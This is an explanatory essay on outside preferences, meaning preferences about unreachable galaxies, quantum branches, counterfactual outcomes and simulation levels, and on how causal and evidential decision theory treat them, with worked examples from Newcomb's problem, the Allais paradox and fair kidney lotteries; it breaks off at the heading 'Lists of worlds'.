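# Preferences about other branches, possible worlds and simulations, and what they change in decision theory

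## What it means to care about facts beyond one's surroundings

An agent can want things to be a certain way in places it will never observe, such as a galaxy too distant for its light to reach the agent, or the world outside a computer simulation. Decision theorists, who study how beliefs and preferences should determine choices, disagree about what difference such wants should make. Consider an example adapted from Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. Ada can send a ship at nearly the speed of light towards a faraway supercluster of galaxies. By the time the passengers have founded a colony, the expansion of the universe will have carried them too far away to send a message back. The launch costs Ada a little money, and she will never learn how the colony fares, but she pays because she wants the people there to live and be happy.

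Ada's launch at least causes the colony to exist. She might also care about people who already live out there, whom no ship or signal of hers could ever reach.

### Utility, worlds, priors and policies

A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers everything that motivates the agent, from bodily cravings to moral commitments, and its numerical precision is an idealisation. It need not track pleasure or welfare. Suppose the launch itself lowers Ada's utility by 5, a thriving colony raises it by 20, and she gives the colony a 60% chance of thriving. Launching then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 20 − 5 = 7, against 0 for staying put.

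A possible world is a complete way for everything to be, including the parts nobody will ever visit. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes how the philosopher David Lewis gave values to whole worlds first. Any less specific proposition X then gets the average value of the worlds where X is true, weighted by their probability given X:

V(X) = Σ P(W | X) · V(W)

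Since the values attach to whole worlds, nothing in the formula confines them to what the agent can see.

A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to possible worlds before any evidence. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. If a lamp on Ada's console will show green or red, and she can launch or hold, she has four policies: always launch, never launch, launch only on green, launch only on red. (Updateless decision theory is the family of rules that choose the policy that is best by the prior.)

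An *outside fact* is a fact about anything beyond the physical surroundings that the agent observes and affects by ordinary causes. An *outside preference* is a preference, held for its own sake, about an outside fact. Lewis's way of assigning values suggests a fairly exact test. Suppose two worlds match in everything within Ada's surroundings, including every experience she will ever have, but the colony thrives in the first and a plague kills everyone there in the third year in the second. Ada's utility function assigns 15 to the first world and −5 to the second, so she has an outside preference. Someone who cared only about her own surroundings would assign both worlds the same number.

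### Five kinds of outside fact

The most ordinary facts beyond one's surroundings concern regions of our own universe that we can no longer affect. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit of human influence at 16.5 billion light years, so a signal that leaves Earth today can never reach anything now farther away than that. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Cubing the ratio of the two distances shows that we could still affect about 4.5% of its volume, which fits Ord's figure of under 5% of visible galaxies.

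We see distant galaxies by light that left them long ago. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in pictures like the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of one small patch of sky, now lie past the event horizon, the distance beyond which light emitted today will never reach us. An agent who wants any inhabitants of such a galaxy to be free of pain today has a preference about something we will never be able to observe.

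Ord reports that cosmologists generally believe the pattern of galaxies continues much the same beyond every horizon. The essay *Concluding Perspective* asks whether a galaxy that will never come into view is any less real than one that will come into view in a trillion years. We cannot affect these regions as long as the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord warns that the limits would need fresh analysis if it did not.

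Other quantum branches are a more disputed case, because physicists and philosophers disagree about whether they exist. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, a measurement with several possible results yields all of them, each in its own branch. An agent who has measured an electron's spin as "up" might want her counterpart who got "down" to have a good life. If the counterpart exists, what the agent did before the split affects both branches, but for practical purposes nothing she does afterwards can help or harm the counterpart.

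People can also care about situations that might have arisen but didn't. Suppose a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two sons inherits the farm, and it comes up heads for the elder. She may still care how the younger would have treated his brother had it come up tails. Most people regard the tails situation as unreal, though Lewis famously took every possible world to be as concrete as ours. Before the toss, the mother could have put conditions in her will that would have bound the younger son. Now that the coin has landed, nothing she does causes anything in the tails situation.

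Some agents might care about mathematical or logically possible structures. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and an agent could want a certain starting pattern never to give rise to anything that suffers, even if nobody ever runs it. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards Platonism, the view that abstract objects such as numbers exist, and 42% favoured nominalism, the view that they don't. Neither view requires that anyone can cause a mathematical fact to change. The two-worlds test is also hard to apply here, because the rule does the same thing to the pattern in every possible world. No two worlds differ over it, so the agent's preference needs a wider range of alternatives that includes ways the mathematics could not in fact turn out.

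The last kind concerns the levels of a simulation. A simulated agent might want the staff of the laboratory that runs the computer to prosper, and a programmer might want the same for the simulated agent. We don't know whether we live in a simulation, but if we do, the computer and its surroundings are as real as anything else. Each level can also affect the other. The operators can rewrite what happens inside the simulation, and a simulated agent's choice changes the computer's memory and perhaps its printed output, which can affect what the operators do next.

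### Beliefs, experiences and means

Believing that something exists beyond one's reach is different from caring about it. Yudkowsky imagines a photon sent into an empty void, which eventually flies so far that nobody could interact with it even in principle. The photon presumably still exists, and believing this takes no extra assumption, because its survival follows from equations that physicists already accept for fitting what they can test. Now suppose Ada wants to launch a ship to found a colony that will be equally out of reach. Her choice depends partly on her beliefs, since she would have no reason to launch if she thought the ship would stop existing on the way. But it also depends on her preferences, since her neighbour could agree with her on every probability and still refuse to spend a cent on the colony.

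Ada wants the colony to thrive, not the experience of having her wish met. If she only wanted the warm feeling, a pill that made her certain for the rest of her life that the colony was thriving would do as well as the ship. But the pill would do nothing for the colonists, so it gives her none of what she wants. A related test is the experience machine, a device that would supply any experiences one liked in place of a real life. The PhilPapers survey found that 77% of respondents would not enter and 13% would. This is decent evidence that most of those philosophers want something besides experiences. It is weaker evidence about outside preferences, because someone might refuse the machine for the sake of real friends and real work close to home.

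An interest in an outside fact can also be purely instrumental. Someone who looks for a hammer to hang a picture has what *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* classes as a derived desire, and the desire goes away once the picture is up. Similarly, a simulated agent might want the operators to be in a good mood only because cheerful operators leave the program running. We can test for this by telling the agent that the program will run for the same length of time whatever happens to the operators, and seeing whether it still cares about them.

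One of the textbook's exercises describes an agent whose only basic desire is that a certain person in India be happy. The agent's utility function assigns one number to every world where that person is happy and a lower number to every other world, whether or not the agent ever finds out. The function would have the same form if the person lived in a galaxy beyond the cosmological event horizon.

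### Causal and evidential decision theory

Preferences alone do not settle a choice. The agent also needs a rule for judging acts, and the two main candidates are causal decision theory, the rule of judging an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory, the rule of judging an act by what one should expect on learning that one has done it. Both take an average of utilities. They weight it differently:

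- Evidential: Σ P(S | A) · U(A and S)
- Causal: Σ P(K) · U(A and K)

S runs over the possible states of the world, and each state's weight is its probability given the act A. K runs over Lewis's dependency hypotheses. Each is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the present act, and its weight stays the same whichever act the agent considers. The two rules mostly agree in everyday cases, because an act that is a sign of an outcome usually also helps cause it. Studying for an exam, for example, is a sign that the student will pass and also helps the student pass.

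Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard version. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

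| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case with a predictor who is right 95% of the time and utility proportional to money. Under the evidential rule, taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. Taking one box is worth more at any accuracy above 50.05%. Under the causal rule, the agent's act cannot change the probability p that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is therefore worth 1,000,000p, and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is 1,000 more whatever p is.

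One argument for taking both boxes imagines a friend who can see inside the opaque one and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent may as well follow that advice without hearing it. Those who take one box reply that nearly everyone who did so left with $1 million, while nearly everyone who took both left with $1,000. Causal decision theorists respond that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying the ticket did not make them rich. On this view, one-boxers were offered better options and then passed up $1,000. Causal decision theorists can grant that an agent would benefit from becoming a one-boxer before the prediction and still maintain that taking only one box is a mistake.

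Awkwardly, the evidential rule can also lead an agent to pay a large sum to stay ignorant. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays 100,000. An evidential agent who could see the contents would take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that, so refusing to pay is worth about 51,000. Paying is worth 950,000 − 100,000 = 850,000, so the agent pays.

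In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) gives a different reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. He argues that such a reliable predictor would have to run a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the chooser, and the chooser cannot rule out being that copy. The copy's choice causes the box to be filled or left empty. This gives even a causal decision theorist some reason to take one box, but only if the copy cares about money that somebody outside the simulation will receive, which is a preference about facts beyond its own surroundings.

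Philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem. In the PhilPapers survey, 39% favoured taking two boxes and 31% one. Specialists lean much further towards two boxes, the causal answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same data, shows that 73% of decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% one, though the group numbered only 48.

The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, but without a predictor. *Decisions are not about changing the world* reproduces a version by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, reason in the same way, and each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the four sums from Newcomb's problem, with "the twin cooperates"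 in place of "the box is full". An agent who follows the causal rule defects, since that adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. If she follows the evidential rule, she compares the two outcomes in which the twins match, $1,000,000 and $1,000, and cooperates.

With a partner who is merely similar, the evidential answer depends on the stakes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a version in which both prisoners serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner serves eight. At an 80% chance of a matching choice, the expected sentence is 2.4 years for staying silent and 4 for confessing. Silence is the better choice only if the chance of a match is above two thirds, compared with 50.05% in the million-dollar game.

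Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, moves the copy to the far half of a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe. A traveller there has a double who does whatever he does, with left and right reversed. The traveller cannot cause the double to throw a stone, but he can ensure that the double throws one by throwing one himself. Leslie thinks this "quasi-causation" is as useful as ordinary causation for bringing about results, and that the case for defecting wrongly assumes the two choices could vary separately. Lewis, whose work Leslie is answering, held that defecting is rational however alike the two players are, because each will be betrayed or not regardless of what he does.

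The players in the dilemma want money only for themselves, but Leslie's traveller may want something in his double's half. Say he values a dead bird there at 10, does not care about birds in his own half, and counts the nuisance of throwing a stone as 3. By the evidential rule, throwing is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and not throwing is worth 0, so he throws. By the causal rule, the double throws with some fixed probability q, so throwing is worth 10q − 3 and not throwing is worth 10q, and he does not throw.

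## Whether a preference about an unreachable fact is coherent

Suppose Ada wants the inhabitants of a galaxy beyond the event horizon, if there are any, to be free of pain. She can send them nothing and will never hear from them. A sceptic might doubt that she has a preference here at all, and argue as follows:

1. An agent prefers one thing to another only if her choices reveal it.
2. None of Ada's choices bears on whether those inhabitants are in pain.
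3. So none of her choices reveals a preference about their pain.
4. So she has no such preference.

### What a choice has to reveal

Decision theory starts fairly close to the sceptic's first premise. Easwaran notes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that the orthodox view of Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey takes preferences between acts with uncertain outcomes as basic. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, a theorem shows that some probabilities and utilities fit them.

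But the premise is much too strong if "choices" means choices people actually make. Most of us would rather lose a finger than a hand, though we have never faced that choice. Savage's own method also requires far more than actual choices. He treats an act as an assignment of an outcome to every state of the world, and he asks the agent to rank all such assignments. These include acts with the same outcome in every state, some of which nobody could perform, such as one that yields a dry picnic whether or not it rains.

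So the premise has to be about hypothetical choices, and Ada meets that requirement. If a lever could somehow relieve any pain in the distant galaxy, Ada would pay $5 to pull it, while her neighbour would pay nothing. The sceptic could object that the lever makes the galaxy reachable, so Ada's choice reveals a different preference. This seems wrong, since in both cases she wants certain beings to be free of pain, and the lever changes only her means of achieving that.

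The lever test doesn't work for every preference. If Ada wanted the galaxy to stay free of all outside interference, pulling a lever would spoil what she wanted. The test also fails for preferences about mathematical facts, which no lever could alter.

Savage's and Jeffrey's axioms restrict how preferences fit together and leave their subject open. Savage requires, for instance, that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Jeffrey gives utilities to propositions, so an agent can rank states of affairs that she has no power over. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of hoping that it won't rain tomorrow. In the textbook, an agent wants something if its utility is higher than that of a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens. Jeffrey's main axiom covers any two propositions A and B that cannot both be true:

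U(A or B) = U(A) · P(A | A or B) + U(B) · P(B | A or B)

Suppose Ada gives utility 30 to the inhabitants being free of pain and 10 to their being in mild pain, with probabilities of 20% and 30%. Given that one of the two is true, the probabilities become 40% and 60%, so "no pain or mild pain" must have utility 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18. If she gave it 35, she would be ranking it above both of the ways it could come true. That would be incoherent, but it would be equally incoherent if the preference were about a fact she could reach.

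A sceptic might instead define utility so that it cannot represent preferences that rationality forbids. Wolfgang Schwarz argues against such definitions. If an agent prefers x to y and would pay to get x, she acts on her desires when she chooses x, even if rationality requires her to be indifferent. Any complaint should be about the desire itself. Similarly, calling Ada's preference in the lever case foolish is different from saying that she has none.

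### When the remote part cancels

An outside preference can still leave everything the agent does unchanged. Let utility be local value plus remote value, U = L + R, and suppose that Ada's acts neither affect the remote part nor give her any evidence about it. The expected remote value is then the same number r for every act, so for any two acts a and b:

EU(a) − EU(b) = (E[L | a] + r) − (E[L | b] + r) = E[L | a] − E[L | b]

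An act worth 10 locally beats an act worth 8 by 2, whether r is 50 or minus a million. The sceptic is therefore right that someone who watched only Ada's choices could not tell her apart from a person who cares only about their own surroundings.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions, and each can fail. One is that Ada's act gives no evidence about the remote part. Suppose that a distant agent resembles her, and that an outcome there is worth 30 to her. If she takes the act worth 10 locally, she should think the outcome 40% likely. If she takes the act worth 8, she should think it 50% likely, which raises the expected remote value by 3:

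| | Local value | Expected remote value | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First act | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Second act | 8 | 15 | 23 |

Under evidential decision theory she takes the second act, and would do so whenever the difference in probability exceeds 2/30, or about 6.7 percentage points. Under causal decision theory she takes the first, because her act does not cause the distant outcome. Her act and the outcome are linked by acausal influence, a dependence based on similarity or logic rather than causation. Proposals for cooperation with distant agents rely on this kind of influence.

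The other assumption is that local and remote value add up. Adding them makes preferences separable, so the ranking of what happens in one place does not depend on what happens in another. Suppose instead that Ada's utility is the square root of the total number of goods, local plus remote. She can have 5 local goods for sure, or an even chance of 0 or 11.

| Goods elsewhere | Sure 5 | Even chance of 0 or 11 |
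| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | ½√0 + ½√11 ≈ 1.66 |
| 100 | √105 ≈ 10.25 | ½√100 + ½√111 ≈ 10.27 |

Ada takes the sure 5 when there are no goods elsewhere and gambles when there are 100. She switches at 10.125 goods. The square-root curve is steep near zero, so an agent with almost nothing has a lot to lose by gambling. Further up, the curve is nearly straight, so she prefers the gamble for its higher average of 5.5. Causal and evidential decision theory agree here, since Ada's choice neither affects the remote goods nor gives her evidence about them.

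Her preferences between sure amounts remain separable, because she prefers 6 local goods to 5 however many there are elsewhere. Only her ranking of gambles changes with the number elsewhere, and it also changes with her beliefs about that number. If she thinks 0 and 100 goods elsewhere are equally likely, the sure 5 has an expected utility of about 6.24 and the gamble about 5.96, so she chooses the sure 5.

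### Should Egypt matter?

Many philosophers find it absurd for remote facts to settle local choices in this way. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) discusses a classic example from population ethics. On the average view, an outcome is better when the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher. A child with welfare 6 would raise the average if everyone else in history averages 5, but would lower it if the ancient Egyptians lived so well that everyone else averages 7. A couple deciding whether to have this child would therefore need to study Egyptology, even though they cannot affect how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

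Wilkinson points out that utility functions that curve or have an upper limit lead to the same problem. There is still a decent reason to want an upper limit, because without one an agent may have to accept what Wilkinson calls fanaticism, the view that for any modest good and any tiny probability, some prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than getting the modest good for certain.

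Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism makes ancient Egypt relevant to decisions again, even for someone who ignores every known fact about it. Suppose an agent prefers a safe option to a long shot at an enormous prize, and add to both the unknown value of what happened in the ancient past. If that value has a wide enough spread, with a real chance of being extremely good or extremely bad, the long shot can become at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. The principle of stochastic dominance, which few decision theorists reject, requires choosing the option with this advantage, so the agent must now take the long shot.

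Wilkinson then imagines that years of research into the ancient Indus Valley would remove all the uncertainty. The agent knows she would go back to the safe option whatever she found, yet she must take the long shot until she has done the research. Wilkinson thinks this is worse than accepting fanaticism.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the intuition behind these cases cannot be right in general. Let W be a lottery in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and heads on toss n creates 2ⁿ happy lives. Let X and Y be lotteries with the same probabilities as W but one fewer life in every outcome. W is clearly better than either one. If what happens far away never affects the ranking of what happens nearby, then having W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than having X here and Y there.

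Russell links the lotteries with one extra coin. On heads, X yields 1 life and Y yields twice W's result minus 1. On tails, they swap. Each still has the required probabilities, but their sum is always twice W's result. The supposedly better pair therefore creates the same number of lives as the worse pair, however the coins land. So full separability contradicts stochastic dominance, at least if lives in one galaxy can make up for lives in another.

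Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* accepts the result and adopts a weaker principle, that distant events should make no difference when they are statistically independent of the local options, as events in ancient Egypt usually are. This principle does not cover Russell's lotteries, because they share a coin. The repair is reasonable, but together with stochastic dominance it implies fanaticism and nearly every verdict of expected value maximisation.

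Russell describes another option, in which near value and far value each have an upper limit and the agent adds the two. This keeps full separability and avoids fanaticism. However, once the value in a distant galaxy is close to its limit, no improvement there can make up for a large loss nearby.

These arguments are mostly about what is morally better. They show that some preferences have odd consequences, but not that non-separable outside preferences are incoherent. Some of these preferences look sensible. For example, a botanist who wants a rare plant to survive somewhere has less reason to guard the last local specimen if a colleague overseas has a greenhouse full of them. Similarly, if she wants life to survive somewhere in the universe, she can have less reason to protect life on Earth if distant galaxies also contain life.

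### Lewis and Heller on other worlds

People could keep remote facts out of local choices by caring only about their own world. Lewis needed such a restriction more than most people because he was a modal realist. *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds* (Bricker 2014) describes his modal realism as the thesis that our cosmos is one of a vast number, all isolated from one another in space, time and causation. On this view, every way things could have gone is how they do go in some world. Robert Adams asked in 1974 what would then be wrong with bringing about an evil, given that it will happen in another world if it does not happen in this one.

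Lewis (1986) addresses this question in "A Road to Indifference?", a section of *On the Plurality of Worlds*. According to Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, Lewis holds that the relevant wants are about oneself. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket knows that somebody will win, but wants to be the winner. Lewis adds that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be a certain way, because the system could not have been different. He thinks the problem arises only for an especially pure utilitarian, who wants to maximise the total good wherever it falls.

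Cresswell finds it strange to answer a moral question by appealing to one's own wants. When poverty abroad comes up, people do say that we are responsible for our own people, but that is a moral position that others reject.

Mark Heller pressed the objection in 2003 with an example about two drowning children, which Cresswell quotes at length. Only Roz, on Earth, can save Righty, and only Lisa, on a distant planet, can save Lefty. A pair of linked electrons in the two women's brains guarantees that exactly one of them will choose to save the child in front of her. Roz knows that exactly one child will drown whatever she does, and Heller thinks she may therefore have no clear duty to save Righty. On Heller's reading, if modal realism is true, everyone is always in Roz's position. Since it is plainly wrong to let a child drown, he concludes that modal realism is false.

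*Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* (Hill 2022) argues that the objection overlooks Lewis's views on decision theory. Suppose Lisa and Lefty are in another possible world, and Roz values each child's survival at 10 and the effort of rowing at −1. By the evidential rule, rowing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and walking past is worth 10, because walking past is a sign that Lisa saves Lefty. By the causal rule, Lefty survives with some fixed probability p. Rowing is worth 10 + 10p − 1 and walking past is worth 10p, so Roz should row. Lewis favoured the causal rule, so he could say that Roz's act makes a difference even if she cares about both children equally.

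Cresswell replies that Heller has misread modal realism. For Lewis, "my counterpart in another world saves the child" means "I could have saved the child", which is why it would be wrong not to save the child. Cresswell grants that Heller's conclusion would follow if the other worlds were disconnected parts of the actual one, and that Lewis may have trouble explaining how they differ from such parts.

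None of this gives Ada a reason to stop caring about distant galaxies. Lewis's point about futility holds only if the system of worlds could not have been different, but the inhabitants of a galaxy in our own world might or might not be in pain. Many people have wants about themselves, but Lewis's reply doesn't require anyone to have only those.

### When the physics changes

Ada also needs a way to specify what her preference is about, and a change in scientific theory can make her specification fail. Suppose a utility function assigns numbers to arrangements of particles, each with an exact position and speed. Quantum mechanics then shows that particles have no such arrangement. The function no longer applies to anything, and the agent has to work out which of the new states correspond to the old ones she valued. Researchers in agent design call this an ontological crisis. It is a particular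 problem for outside preferences, because Ada can only describe the inhabitants of a galaxy she will never visit, whereas she can point to her neighbour and want *that* person to be happy, whatever people turn out to consist of.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, traces the difficulty to a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, preferences are a function from worlds to numbers, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy. Such a function can depend on facts the agent never observes, so it allows outside preferences. But it must define whatever the agent values in terms of physical details. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function must include a way to identify beauty from the arrangement of quarks.

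Demski proposes to start from events, the things an agent can think about, such as "the colony thrives". He draws on a framework by Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Events can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", and each has a utility that must agree with the utilities of its parts, as in Jeffrey's axiom above. The agent never needs to evaluate a whole world, and complete worlds need not even exist, because the axioms assume that any event, however detailed, can be divided further.

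The proposal also admits preferences that no computer could evaluate world by world. In Demski's example, a world is worth 10 if the agent ever presses a button and −10 if she never does. A program that reads the history of the universe day by day will stop if it finds a press, but if there is none, it will run forever without establishing that. A wish that life never die out anywhere has the same structure.

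An agent who works with events needs only a probability that she will ever press the button. She might start with a 50% chance that she never presses it, 25% that she presses it on day one, 12.5% on day two, and so on. Her expected utility is then 0. After one day without a press, the chance that she ever presses it falls to one third and her expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, the chance is 20% and her expected utility is −6. The arithmetic is simple, though Demski notes that such an agent would press the button at once. He does not claim to have solved the underlying paradox, and he admits that an agent with coherent beliefs could keep expecting to press the button and never do it.

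In a review posted below the essay, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that ontology change is a real problem but thinks the proposal offers at best a hint of a solution. In her view, Demski would still have to specify the language in which the agent frames propositions, explain how observations change their desirability, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She also thinks a theory can keep utility functions, as her own, infra-Bayesian physicalism, does. Its utility function uses everyday concepts such as "person", and the agent learns physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave.

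Kosoy also doubts that events make uncomputable preferences easy to handle. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and a press happens on day n exactly if the program halts after n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite run of days, but the probability that a press ever happens is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. So the agent cannot calculate the expected utility, even though she is dealing only with events.

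In the discussion that followed, Demski asked what a fixed set of everyday concepts could do for someone who values beautiful things whether or not anyone sees them. Kosoy replied that "thing" and "exist" are too vague for this preference to be well defined, though she could make sense of valuing wild nature or wanting a particular computation to have a certain result. Ada's wish about pain is better defined than the wish for unseen beauty, because she has nearby examples of pain and can ask whether a distant creature's state is relevantly like them.

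## Preferences about what might have been

Some outside preferences affect everyday choices far more than Ada's wish about a distant galaxy does. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) describe a hospital that has one kidney and two patients who need it equally and have an equal right to it. One patient gets the kidney and the other dies. Most people would find this outcome less bad if they learned that the hospital had chosen by a fair lottery, because the patient who died would have lived if the lottery had gone the other way.

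An agent has a preference about a counterfactual fact if she cares which of two situations she is in when they differ only in what would have happened otherwise. In practice, such situations usually also differ in some actual fact, such as the surgeon's instructions for what to do if a coin landed tails. If the agent cares about the instructions themselves, she has an ordinary local preference. If she cares about them only because they determine what would have happened to the other patient, she has an outside preference.

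Regret is a feeling, so it is part of what actually happens. Suppose Tom turns down a secure job for an exciting one and is soon unemployed. If he would no longer mind having turned down the secure job once a drug blocked all his regret, he dislikes only the feeling. If he would still think it worse to be unemployed after turning down a secure job than without ever having been offered one, he cares about what would have happened.

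A dislike of risk is also different from a preference about what might have been. It counts against a gamble because the possible results are spread out, and it need not continue once the gamble is over. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, agents have an attitude to risk as well as probabilities and utilities. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that in this theory a gamble is never better than its best prize. The theory therefore cannot explain why someone would prefer a lottery for the kidney to giving it to either patient outright, when the two results are equally good.

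Preferences about what might have been also differ from updateless choice. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays because of what it would have received had a coin landed the other way.

### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles, A or B and then C or D. Suppose someone draws one ball from an urn of 100. The prizes are in millions of francs:

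| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais favoured A over B and D over C, and experimenters have repeatedly found the same pattern in similar choices. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais offered the case as an argument about "the rational man" and not the "real man". Savage first made choices that violated his own theory, then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

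No utility function over money alone fits the pattern. Let u(0) = 0. Preferring A to B requires

u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.89 · u(100), so 0.11 · u(100) > 0.10 · u(500).

Preferring D to C requires 0.10 · u(500) > 0.11 · u(100), which is the exact opposite.

The pattern also violates Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an agent should ignore any state in which both options give the same result. The principle is a form of separability between possible results instead of between places. A and B pay the same as each other on balls 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other balls, A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

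Allais thought it foolish to give up a guaranteed 100 million for a gamble with even a 1% chance of nothing, but he thought someone who will probably win nothing anyway may as well try for 500 million. He also thought that a 1% chance of nothing matters more when it is the only chance of nothing, as in B, than when it is added to an 89% chance of nothing, as in D.

The pattern becomes consistent if "nothing, when 100 million was certain" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing". Give plain nothing a utility of 0, 100 million a utility of 10, 500 million a utility of 12, and nothing-when-100-million-was-certain a utility of −20:

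- A: 10
- B: 0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.9
- C: 0.11 × 10 = 1.1
- D: 0.10 × 12 = 1.2

Any utility below −10 for the new outcome would give the same choices.

It is hard to say how the two nothings differ. On ball 11, someone who chose B would have had 100 million from A, and someone who chose D would likewise have had 100 million from C. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, work out the choices of an agent who minimizes her largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from what the other option would have paid on the same ball. With the utilities above for plain money, the largest regret is 2 for A and C, and 10 for B and D, so she chooses A and C, which isn't Allais's pattern.

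Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this problem by making the preference about a guarantee. On their account, winning nothing after a risky choice is worse if the agent would have been guaranteed a win had she chosen differently. Option A guarantees a win and option C does not, even though C would have paid on ball 11. So she cares about what her chances would have been, which is a more specific concern than "I could have had 100 million".

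In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) doubt that anyone should feel this way. They split each gamble into two stages. There is an 89% chance that the agent leaves at once, with 100 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. Otherwise she gets the option she chose beforehand, either 100 million for sure or a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. The overall chances are the same as Allais's. If she reaches the second stage and wins nothing, she has missed the same prizes in both problems, and the first stage, where the problems differ, is over. This is a good argument against explaining the pattern by a feeling of regret, but it is weaker against someone who cares about the guarantee she gave up, because it is still true that she had one.

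### A fair lottery for one kidney

The economist Peter Diamond gave a simpler example in 1967. A hospital planner has one kidney for two patients, Ann and Bob, and values either one getting it at 10. The planner can give it to Ann, give it to Bob, or toss a coin, with Bob getting it on heads and Ann on tails. The coin toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, so a planner who cares only about who gets the kidney has no reason to prefer it. Many people think the toss is better. Bradley and Stefansson (2023) argue in *Fairness and risk attitudes* that this judgement undermines one of the best-known arguments for utilitarianism, by the economist John Harsanyi.

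Now suppose the planner values "Bob gets the kidney, and Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way" at 12, and values the same outcome with the names swapped at 12 too. The toss is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 12 = 12. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend the toss, because by setting up the lottery the planner makes it true that the loser would have won on the other result.

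This view needs to explain why the planner shouldn't toss again. If the coin lands heads, giving Bob the kidney seems no better than it was before the toss, and a second toss seems as fair as the first. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, answer that a second toss would leave Bob with an overall chance of only a quarter and Ann with three quarters. On their account, chances are valuable in themselves, and a half chance of the kidney is worth more than half as much as the kidney. If the value of a chance were its square root, for instance, two half chances would be worth about 1.41 in total, while giving one patient the kidney for certain would be worth 1.

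They also consider a version with a third person and a small loss. Suppose the planner can either give Cleo a good worth 1 or toss a coin between Ann and Bob, with the winner getting only 0.95. A planner who wants to spread the chances may choose the toss. But once Bob has won, she can give him 0.95 or give Cleo 1, and Cleo looks like the better choice. A planner who foresaw this would never toss the coin.

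Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the toss has already benefited Ann and Bob by giving each a chance, and that switching to Cleo would destroy this benefit. The planner can therefore expect to keep to her plan. This reply assumes that a chance still matters after the coin has landed, which is the point in dispute. But the objection assumes the opposite, so it gives little independent reason to call the planner irrational.

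### Lists of worlds

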